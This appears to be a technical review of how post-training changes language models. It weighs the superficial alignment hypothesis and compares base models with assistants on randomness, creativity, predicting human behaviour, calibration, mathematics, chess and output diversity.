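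These results refute the idea that a handful of examples is enough for every task. They are less informative about where the skill came from, because accuracy would rise in the same way if post-training only made the model do often what it could already do rarely. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively.

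Knowledge of recent events is a clearer case, because a model cannot have learned about an event from text written before it happened. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff of Llama 3 8B's pretraining data, and taught them to the model. They found that a model already trained to answer multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model did. Post-training can therefore add knowledge, although the word "almost" in the hypothesis leaves room for some of this.

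Lambert sees post-training as elicitation, but still argues on Interconnects that the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong, because post-training now changes how a model works through a problem as well as how its answer sounds. An assistant that writes a long chain of reasoning before answering scores higher on reasoning tests.

### Changing only the last layer

One way to separate style from skill is to transfer only the most superficial changes from an assistant to its base model. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did this with Llama 2. The last layer of the network is a matrix W that turns the network's internal state h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of the base model and trained a correction ΔW, so that the scores

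(W + ΔW) · h

gave probabilities as close as possible to those of Meta's chat version. The correction can change which words the model picks, but not how the network processes a given text.

| Test | Model size | Base model | Last layer changed | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
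| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On two safety tests, the correction eliminated toxic and harmful answers as completely as full chat training did. In mathematics, it achieved only 53% of the chat version's gain for the smaller model and 62% for the larger.

One problem was to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new last layer, it started with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat version followed the same steps and reached the right total, $694.

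A change of style can improve reasoning because once the model has written the opening of a step-by-step solution, it reads those words as part of its input, and the unchanged layers then compute something different. It is therefore misleading to call everything the last layer can do "superficial". The remaining gap shows that chat training also changed the earlier layers in useful ways, but those changes could still bring out abilities the model learned in pretraining.

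### The shortest program that solves a task

These arguments use different measures of how much post-training adds, such as the number of examples or the part of the network that changes. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all to bits. A task T is a distribution of questions together with a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at a score δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

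C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, using θ) ≥ δ }

If the program has no access to θ, the same formula gives the task's complexity from scratch, C(T_δ). A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably need to be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many such tasks, a short program is enough once it can use a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without setting a threshold for "short" or for a good score.

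They build programs in three ways, each of which corresponds to an earlier argument for the hypothesis:

| Method | What the program contains | What it does when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data, as in LIMA | Compressed training examples | Trains the model on them, then answers questions |
| Parameters | The weights of a small add-on to the network | Attaches the add-on, then answers questions |
| Prompts, as in URIAL | A compressed prompt | Puts the prompt before each question |

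The model itself compresses the text. A token it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes very few bits to store. The length also includes the Python script that runs everything, but not standard software libraries.

On GSM8K, the main example, three pretrained models (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B) scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with only the question as a prompt. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B, whose weights take up about 64 gigabytes, to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs use prompts. If this one does too, its script takes up 3,704 bits, which leaves 654 bits for the prompt, or about 650 tokens at an average of one bit per token.

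545 bytes are too few to teach a network arithmetic and English, so nearly all of the information behind the 72.2% must come from pretraining. Some of the increase probably comes from format, because a base model given a bare question may not write its answer where the scoring software looks for it. Other tasks gave similar results. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

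Further improvement takes a much longer program. One of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times as long, raised Olmo 3 32B only to 78.4%, and still longer programs brought no substantial gain. The hypothesis and the power law are compatible because a few examples can provide most of an achievable score, while the last few points can take far more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and those of Raghavendra and colleagues, as long as claims about superficiality specify the score.

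They also disagree with Chen and colleagues that superficial changes are those in the last layer. When they trained only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than others they had found. A change spread across the network can be simpler to describe than one confined to its last layer.

### What post-training saves

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then tested SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 7B before any training, after pretraining and after post-training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K in their tests, and after pretraining it scored at most 67.6%. To reach 67.6%, however, the pretrained model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes. On IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as avoiding commas, it needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score.

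SmolLM3's pretrained model kept scoring higher on GSM8K as program length increased, up to about 6.2 gigabytes, the size of a complete retrained copy of the network. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little further difference. A user can therefore get nearly the best performance from the post-trained model with a short instruction, but might have to train the pretrained model further first.

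SmolLM3's best GSM8K score was also higher after post-training, at 82.8% compared with 58.4%. A 6.2-gigabyte program could still have brought the pretrained model to 82.8% by containing the post-trained model's weights and using them in place of the pretrained ones. The search did not find this program because it only covered training on examples of the task.

All the estimates are upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Each figure shows that a program of that length is enough, but a shorter one may exist. Nobody can yet estimate how long a program would have to be without any model, so pretraining's total contribution remains unmeasured.

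The comparison between pretrained and post-trained models has two further weaknesses. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. They also count only the first stage of training as pretraining, so Olmo 3's midtraining falls between the two checkpoints. That stage included a large share of synthetic mathematics and question-answering, and may account for some of the apparent benefit of post-training.

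### Useful models close to the original weights

If post-training adds little information, good models for particular tasks might lie very close to the pretrained one. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for them by adding random noise to a model's weights. They define solution density as the probability that such noise raises the model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

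Here ε is a vector of small random numbers, one for each weight. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the density rose with model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The improved versions were specialized, and those that did best on one task tended to do worse on others.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method with no gradual learning. They made up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scored each on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new problems by vote. The method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It failed on networks with no pretraining and did nothing for the tiny GPT-2, so random guessing works only when pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs.

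Much of the gain came from putting answers in the right format. For Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. Many of the models, including this one, had already been trained as assistants, so their neighbourhoods reflect post-training as well as pretraining. Gan and Isola did get large gains from the Olmo 3 7B base model, but they leave open how far the method could go beyond a model's existing abilities.

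Nearby experts may not be necessary for these gains. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then replaced the noise in the weights with a fixed random preference for some tokens over others in each copy of the model. They kept the same selection and voting. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised Olmo 3 7B Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, a vote among ordinary samples scored 92.1%, about the same as the 91.7% for noisy weights.

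Variety, selection and voting can explain most of the improvement, though Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that experts exist nearby. Their results are still evidence of unused ability, and more direct evidence than the original, because the frozen model was already producing the right answers often enough for voting to select them.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, trained models by setting some weights to zero and leaving every other weight unchanged. They call this Deletion Tuning. It works on one matrix in each layer, the gate projection, which controls how strongly internal signals pass through the layer. Each weight w in that matrix gets a trainable number g, and during training the network uses

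w · σ(α · g)

As training proceeds, α increases and pushes the logistic factor σ(α · g) towards 0 or 1. At the end, the network keeps the weights with positive g and deletes the rest.

In the main reinforcement learning runs, the method deleted fewer than 0.05% of all weights. It matched ordinary training of every weight on the largest models:

| Model and test | Before | All weights trained | Deletion Tuning |
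|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base, six mathematics tests | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, six mathematics tests | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

On smaller models, deleting weights improved scores less than full training did. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct reached 54.4% on GSM8K with deletions and 60.5% with full training. The model also had to be trained to find which weights to delete. When Lu and colleagues chose them by a standard measure of importance, without training, no model's score rose by more than 2.4 points.

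Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training can work by selection alone. They also report that it gives models new capabilities, citing a tuned Qwen 2.5 7B that solved 80.1% of problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 74.0% for the base model. Tuning did extend what the model could solve within 128 attempts, but the base model might have solved the extra problems with more attempts. More evidence is needed to establish whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability.

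### Why a small change can still teach something new

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, make the best case for inferring from such results that the model already knew everything, and also provide a counterexample. They trained one list of numbers for each layer of a model and added it to that layer's output in the same way for every question. Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, reached 74.5% with about a hundred times as many trained numbers.

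The added numbers are the same for every question, so any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the expertise and that the added numbers only led it to use that expertise. That is a reasonable interpretation for tasks like these, although 15 of the 18 models had already had some instruction tuning.

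They also trained models on a letter cipher and a lookup table with arbitrary rules, which no model could have learned in pretraining. The same constant push taught these as well as LoRA did. The base model could already use a table, so the tiny change only had to supply its contents. A small update can therefore store something entirely new, and we can't tell whether it has from its size alone.

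A small share of the weights can also contain a lot of information. The list of deletions for Llama 3 8B takes up 8.4 megabytes after compression, or about 67 million bits. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' count, the compressed training data for GSM8K take up about 30 million bits, so the list could hold all of them twice. Deletion Tuning writes no new values, but the choice of which weights to delete can itself carry information, just as someone can leave almost any short message on a page of random text by crossing out the right letters. The tuned models did better on new problems, so the deletions did more than memorise the training answers. However, that improvement could come either from learning a general method or from bringing out one the model already had.

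The training method also affects how much a model has to change to reach a given score. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen 2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. Supervised fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. If the same score can take such different amounts of change, the size of a change is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

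Finally, Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, even when they used a large dataset in the search. The prime factors of a 250-digit number fit in about 100 bytes, but finding them can take years of processor time. The number completely determines its factors, yet a person who is told them learns something they could not have worked out alone. Similarly, pretrained weights can contain nearly all the information needed to solve a problem, but the user still depends on post-training to find the small missing part.

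## What do base models do better than the assistants made from them?

Base models usually beat the assistants made from them at tasks where a good answer has to be unpredictable, and at predicting what people will do. Base models' confidence is also a better guide to whether their answers are right. On questions with a single right answer, assistants mostly do as well or better, and several reported exceptions depend on the prompt or the scoring.

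Nearly all of this evidence is about default behaviour, so it leaves open whether a better prompt would close the gap.

### Random numbers and guessing games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions. One is Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct. The other three come from Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe, one after each successive stage: instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

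West and Potts first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, though 7 was the most common, as it tends to be with people. The post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. Raising the sampling temperature of the 8B assistants did not make their answers as even as the base model's, because much of the extra randomness produced outputs that were not valid numbers.

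In one exception, all three Tülu models at 70B used the eleven possible numbers more evenly than the base model did when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once. But the post-trained models' sequences still didn't look random, because they most often had no repeats, which a truly random process would produce only about once in 650 tries. Truly random sequences most often contain three repeats, as the base models' did.

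Predictable players do badly in games such as rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the probabilities of the model's next move. The program always played the move that beat the most probable one. If a model gave rock a probability of 90%, the program played paper and won nine times in ten. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most probable one.

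The net score is the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. A player who chose uniformly at random would score 0 at rock-paper-scissors and +71.4 at hide-and-seek.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | +33.8 | +51.0 |
| Tülu, instruction tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | +6.2 |
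| Tülu, with DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best on every measure, though it still lost at rock-paper-scissors. In hide-and-seek, instruction tuning and DPO each lowered the Tülu models' scores by more than 30 points, while reinforcement learning lowered them by only about 3 to 5 more. At rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

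The scores exaggerate the practical disadvantage, because an ordinary opponent cannot see a model's probabilities. An assistant that can run code could also use a random number generator. The results are still good evidence that post-training makes a model's own choices more predictable.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts also asked the 70B models for four-line poems on everyday subjects. For four subjects, they took five poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model. People recruited through the research platform Prolific compared the poems in pairs, 720 times in all. Some judged which poem was more original, some which was more pleasant, and some which they preferred. West and Potts then used the comparisons to rank the 15 poems on each subject.

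On each of the four subjects, the poem ranked most original came from the base model. If the three models had been equally likely to win each time, the base model would have won all four about once in 81 tries. Its winning poem about coffee began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within." By contrast, all five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep began with "Softly".

Post-trained models wrote the most pleasant poem on all four subjects and the preferred poem on three. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (average rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Preference training would therefore favour pleasant poems even if raters could recognise original ones.

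The contest counted only the best poem on each subject, which helps a model whose poems vary a lot. The base model's typical poem was not popular, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. A reader willing to discard several bad poems to get one original one may do better with the base model, but someone who asks for a single poem will probably prefer the assistant's.

### Predicting what people do

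To imitate people, a model has to reproduce their mistakes and inconsistencies as well as their good decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers a whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a string such as "bloodshed" was an English word and another if it was not.

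Binz and colleagues recorded the probability p that a model gave to each participant's actual response, then averaged −log p across responses. A lower average means a better prediction. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, averaged 1.557, equivalent to giving each response a probability of about 21%.

In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, but only slightly. The average effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. By convention, even 0.2 counts as small.

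However, the effect has grown in newer models. The effect size for instruction-tuned Qwen models was 0.02 in Qwen 2, 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people.

Overconfidence could explain part of the loss. Suppose 70% of people choose option A and the rest choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 70% gets an average score of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% gets 1.39, although both correctly predict that A is more popular. If post-training only made models more deterministic in this way, an assistant's top prediction would be right as often as its base model's. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the assistants' top predictions were right less often, so greater determinism cannot be the only cause.

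Further training can make a model more human-like. Centaur is a language model that researchers fine-tuned on people's choices from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments absent from its training data, fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Centaur learned to give the answers that people gave, rather than the correct and helpful answers that ordinary post-training teaches.

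Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base models and assistants predicted 10,050 human decisions in games that last several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the assistant's did in 22. Base models still won by about five to one when both models received the same plain text, so the chat template was not the cause. Assistants can be the better predictors, however, when people behave much as a textbook recommends.

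Assistants did better than base models in 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent. Even within bargaining, assistants did better on first-round decisions, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models did better on later decisions, by 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people play. In one-off games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the game-theoretic equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The assistants' predictions correlated with this equilibrium at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. In longer games, people retaliate and return favours, so their choices depend on what has already happened. This explanation is plausible, and the assistants' success in one-off games counts against the idea that post-training simply damaged the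 models.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment. One likely reason is that Psych-201 transcripts include the participant's earlier responses, so most predictions there follow a long history, as in the later rounds of a game.

### Knowing how likely an answer is to be right

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

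ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 80% confidence and gets 40 right, then answers another 50 with 100% confidence and gets 35 right. The gap is 0 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, so the ECE is 0.15.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the problem well known. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. These are averages over the six pairs:

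| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Assistant, plain text | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Assistant, chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. The base models of Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B both had an ECE of about 0.06, but in the chat template the ECE was 0.11 for Llama and 0.42 for Gemma. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) also found that the assistant was worse calibrated than its base model in all seven of its Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

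Some of the overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed assistants a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that it was right. Their confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. Putting the answer in the user's turn therefore improved calibration without any training.

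Pretraining encourages calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by giving those answers less probability, so pretraining tends to remove such errors. To test this, they sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but reasoning step by step first could worsen their calibration, even without post-training.

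Rewarding only correct answers has the opposite effect. Suppose A is the right answer with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the model answers A with probability q. Its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest when q is 1, so without a KL penalty, training pushes the model towards always answering A. It would then be right 70% of the time. A calibrated model that answered A 70% of the time and B 30% would be right only 58% of the time. Training thus makes the sampled answers more accurate but the model's probabilities less informative.

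Instruction tuning can cause overconfidence too, but some of it is avoidable. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) tested slightly changing the training target in instruction tuning to give a little probability to tokens other than the one in the example answer. This reduced calibration error and had a negligible effect on accuracy.

### The alignment tax

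Researchers call a loss of general ability through post-training an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = score of the pretrained model − score of the post-trained model

An "alignment tax" is the performance a model loses when trained to follow human preferences, so a negative tax is a gain. OpenAI used the term in 2022, after RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language benchmarks. Mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced the losses.

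How much performance a model loses in post-training depends on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured three tasks before and after DPO, in eight training runs. The average score for extracting information fell by 0.55 points, too little to detect reliably. The score for producing JSON, a structured data format, fell by 3.52 points, and the score on a routing task that required a short label fell by 30.16 points. The preference data mostly favoured long answers, so the large drop in routing may come more from a learned habit of writing at length than from a reduced ability to choose the right label.

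On general knowledge tests, post-training often lowers accuracy only slightly or raises it. In the six pairs tested on MMLU, every assistant was more accurate than its base model. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose in three of the seven pairs and fell in four, by at most 2.6 points.

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, reported much larger losses in mathematics. They compared eight pairs of base models and assistants by pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct. On GSM8K, with no worked examples in the prompt, the Llama 3 70B base model solved 90.8% of the problems and its assistant scored 32.7 points lower. With eight worked examples, the base model solved 95.4% and the assistant 91.5%. The assistant could evidently solve most of these problems, so its low score without examples was not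 due to a lack of mathematical ability.

Munjal and colleagues also started each of a base model's attempts from a different one of its most probable first tokens, but used only ordinary repeated sampling for the assistants. Starting from different tokens guarantees some variety, which helps on pass@20. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the sampling method.

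The result also depends on the problems and the scoring. On the competition problems in Math-500, post-training raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters from 29.0% to 67.2%, but made little difference to the largest models. The base version of Qwen 3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than the assistant with one scoring program, but only 0.8 points higher with another, because the programs differ in how they read mathematical notation.

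On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs when the prompt contained no examples. The two largest gaps are doubtful, because the base models of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests an error in the data. Lucky guesses may also explain some of the base models' advantage. A base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 93% on the diagnosis problems, while the far larger DeepSeek V3.1 base model scored 68%. If these problems have few possible answers, 20 varied guesses will often include the right one.

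Assistants usually outperform base models, but these results show that the reverse can happen under some test conditions. This doesn't mean that base models are generally better at mathematics.

### Where assistants match or beat base models

One might expect base models to know real-world statistics better, since their probabilities are less distorted. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested this with questions based on large American surveys, such as whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. They compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the true share of the population. A score of 100 means the two are statistically indistinguishable, and 0 means the model does no better than a simple guess made without knowing the statistics.

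On 94 questions that combined two or more characteristics, such as age and income, the assistants' average score matched or beat the base model's in every family tested. But all the models did badly. The best averaged 17 out of 100 when the researchers read its probabilities for the possible answers, and 33 when they asked it to choose a percentage range. Because the scores were so low, this is weak evidence that assistants know more, but it counts against the idea that base models contain an accurate picture of the population and post-training spoils it.

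Base models do better than their assistants on some small language tasks and worse on others. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested whether Qwen 3 models choose a word that fits what comes next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right word is "an", because "accountant" follows. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly slightly more often than the assistants did. In another task, a text said that four of five dogs had left, and the right continuation was "there is", because one dog remained. The larger assistants did much better on this task than the base models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the first task resembles pretraining text, while the second involves arithmetic, which post-training emphasises.

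On a plain request, the evidence favours each kind of model as follows:

| Task | Usually better | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable choices | Base model | Some assistants use numbers more evenly in a sequence |
| Original short poems | Base model | People usually prefer an assistant's poem |
| Predicting people after a long history of choices | Base model | Training on human choices can improve predictions |
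| Predicting one-off choices in simple games and lotteries | Assistant | The advantage disappears in later rounds |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | Base model | Less reliable with step-by-step reasoning |
| Multiple-choice knowledge tests | Assistant, or about equal | Small losses for some models on MMLU-Pro |
| Mathematics and medical calculation | Mixed | Depends on examples, sampling and scoring |
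| Population statistics | Assistant, or about equal | All models score poorly |

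## Is an ability that the assistant stops showing lost or only hidden?

When an assistant does worse than its base model at a task, researchers can try to restore the ability with a better prompt or a little further training. If a prompt restores it, the ability was only hidden. If only training restores it, the ability had become harder to reach, and if neither works, it is lost.

The last two verdicts are always provisional, because there may be a good prompt that nobody has tried. Training can also mislead, since it may teach an ability from scratch instead of restoring it. Suppose 500 examples bring a skill back. If a model that never had the skill would need 50,000, the assistant had probably kept most of it. But if 500 would be enough for that model too, we can't infer from the quick recovery what the assistant had kept.

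### The chess puzzle

Slatton (2023) reported that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player. It beat the chess program Stockfish set to about 1700 and never attempted an illegal move. GPT-4, a chat model released earlier that year, had lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even when Slatton described the board and let it reason. Slatton concluded that the problem was with chat models trained by RLHF.

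The successful model was a completion model, which continues raw text. To play against it, a person gives it the written record of the game so far, and the model predicts the next move. The header of Carlini's record named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. After a few dozen games, Carlini found that the model still played remarkably well in positions that had never occurred online, so it was not just reciting known games.

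In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models at chess against Stockfish's lowest setting. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a summary of the test, reports that the same completion model did far better than all the others. Dynomight considered four explanations: that instruction tuning destroys a skill large base models have, that this model had seen more chess, that its architecture was different, or that different kinds of training data compete.

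The first explanation has two problems. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is itself instruction-tuned, as its name indicates, so a model can still play good chess after some post-training. The gap between base and chat models was also much smaller in other families. Dataconomy reports that Llama 3.1 70B and its instruction-tuned version both struggled. Training data may explain more. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, points out that OpenAI included chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher.

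Dynomight then found prompts that made GPT-4o, a chat model, play almost as well as the completion model, so most of GPT-4o's chess skill was hidden rather than lost. According to Willison's summary, two changes helped most. One was to include three examples of a game record with a valid next move. The other was to have the model repeat all the previous moves before adding its own, so that it was again continuing a game record.

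The results for the older chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, are less clear. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes experiments from a 2023–24 research training programme. The chat model chose an illegal move in about 5% of positions with the best prompt and a little over 25% with the worst. The completion model did so in 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black. At 5% per move, a player has about a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal one, compared with 90% at 0.25%. With the best prompts, however, there was no clear difference between the two models in how much their moves weakened their position.

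Every model given further training on good moves still made more illegal moves than the completion model. Models that saw the whole game in one block made fewer than models trained on the same games laid out as alternating messages from a user and an assistant.

By the test above, that reliability looks lost. But readers objected that the training may have been too short, and that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may adjust only a small add-on to the network. We also don't know whether the chat and completion models were trained on the same chess games. The safest reading is that the chat model could still find good moves, but that nobody established whether its knowledge of the rules was lost or only hidden.

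Later tests confirm that performance depends heavily on the format. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models played 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. They could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, but they did not get the history of the game, so they could not use Dynomight's trick of repeating the moves. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 won one game, lost two and drew 27. Models trained to reason won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others 0.7%. Even so, the strongest model rated against a chess engine, o3 at its low reasoning setting, reached only about 758 Elo.

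Assistants have since become much better at chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. The three sets of ratings use different scales, so the exact gains are uncertain. But an assistant can evidently play good chess, so the failures of 2023 and 2024 were not an inevitable result of training a model to chat.

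### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Chess is a narrow skill, and OpenAI keeps its base models secret. The loss of variety that West and Potts found in random numbers and poems affects many more tasks, and researchers can trace it in open checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues traced it across 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, turned each answer into an embedding, and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs. They ignored any reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

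The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Line of models | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think was trained on the answers of only two models, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1, and nearly all of its loss of variety came at that stage. Instruct was trained on a broader mix and lost more of its variety in DPO. RL-Zero skips both stages and kept most of the base model's variety, but was much less accurate. Its versions solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

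The loss of variety is in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at wording could conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering makes Think's answers less diverse. They began the model's reply with an empty reasoning section, so that it answered at once. Accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks, but diversity did not change on nearly all tasks. Stories were a partial exception, where diversity recovered 0.046 of the 0.34 lost. The loss of diversity therefore comes from the model's weights, not from the reasoning it writes before answering.

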